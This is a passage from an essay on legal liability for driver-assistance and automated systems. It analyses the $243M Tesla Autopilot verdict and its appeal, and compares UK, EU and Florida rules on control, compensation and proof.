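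The two sides also disagree about how the verdict will affect future cars. Tesla says that companies will abandon safety features if juries punish them when a driver misuses one, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, saying that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. Tesla's warning would be more persuasive if the plaintiffs had attacked it for offering emergency braking at all, but they mainly wanted it to limit a feature it was already selling.

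Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September the plaintiffs told the court that Autopilot's defects had led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The judges could still reduce the award or overturn it.

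### Control, money and proof

| Regime | Who answers | Does it follow control? | Role of ability to pay | Role of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2024 Act | Self-driving entity, licensed operator, user-in-charge | Closely | Companies need good financial standing | The user-in-charge must prove her immunity |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Closely, and the duties move if a deployer redesigns the system | Small | Companies must keep records |
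| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, or an importer if the manufacturer is abroad | Closely for the manufacturer, hardly at all for the importer | Gives the victim someone within the EU to sue | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect |
| Florida jury verdict | Anyone the jury finds at fault | Roughly | Can affect the size of punitive damages | The plaintiffs had to prove the defect and its effect |

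Rules that impose duties in advance match responsibility to control most closely, because it would be pointless to order an importer to fix braking software that it can't change. Once someone is hurt, legislators and courts have to weigh control alongside other considerations, including who will pay.

The Tesla case would have come out differently under the EU's new product liability directive, even though Tesla and McGee would have had the same control over the car. When a defect and another person's act together cause an injury, the directive doesn't let the manufacturer pay the victim less because that person was partly responsible. If a court valued the losses at the same $129 million and found that a defect helped cause the crash, Tesla would owe all of it and could try to recover part from McGee under national law. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so it would give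 no basis for the other $200 million.

Even within the US, the result depends on who gets hurt. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who died was the driver, according to Marquette University Law School. If McGee had died and his family had sued, the same 67% share of the fault would have kept them from collecting anything from Tesla in most states.

Proof matters just as much. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who found crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Tesla says the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Either way, a family that couldn't afford such an expert would have had a weaker case. Fortune (2023) reported that another jury cleared Autopilot of responsibility for a fatal crash that year, after Tesla said there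 was no evidence that the driver had switched it on.

### Liability without control

The law can make companies liable for things they never controlled, so a company's liability for a machine does not show that it has gained the control drivers have lost. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer must pay for a crash caused by software it has never seen, and an EU importer can owe compensation for a design it had no part in. Legislators have good reasons for both rules, since victims need the money and these companies can spread the cost.

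The British Act distinguishes between legal status and control. The user-in-charge counts as the driver for the purposes of other laws, but under the Act this doesn't mean she caused anything the vehicle did if in fact she didn't.

The jury's percentages are also a poor measure of control. The jurors were asked to divide responsibility for the harm, which depends on what each party knew and how badly it behaved, as well as on how far it could have changed what the car did. Tesla's 33% share supports the redistribution view only indirectly, through the underlying evidence that Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how it would respond to inattentive drivers. Even if the Eleventh Circuit overturned the verdict, Tesla would still have made those decisions.

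Besides assigning liability, the law can create control by imposing duties. When the British rules on transition demands take effect, carmakers will have to give people time to take over, so someone who would have had a fraction of a second may have long enough to act. If the EU's oversight rules work, a hospital will have to give someone the authority to stop the robot. The threat of liability can have a similar effect, since a manufacturer that must pay for faulty updates has a reason to test them and to monitor its machines. In these cases people redistribute control deliberately, which supports the view that engineering alone doesn't determine who has it.

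A company can keep control over a machine even when people harmed by that machine have no legal remedy. In 2026 a Florida senator proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allow punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March and that he could bring it back. If it had passed, families in later cases might have recovered less from Tesla, or nothing, but Tesla would still have chosen the roads where its customers could turn on Autopilot.
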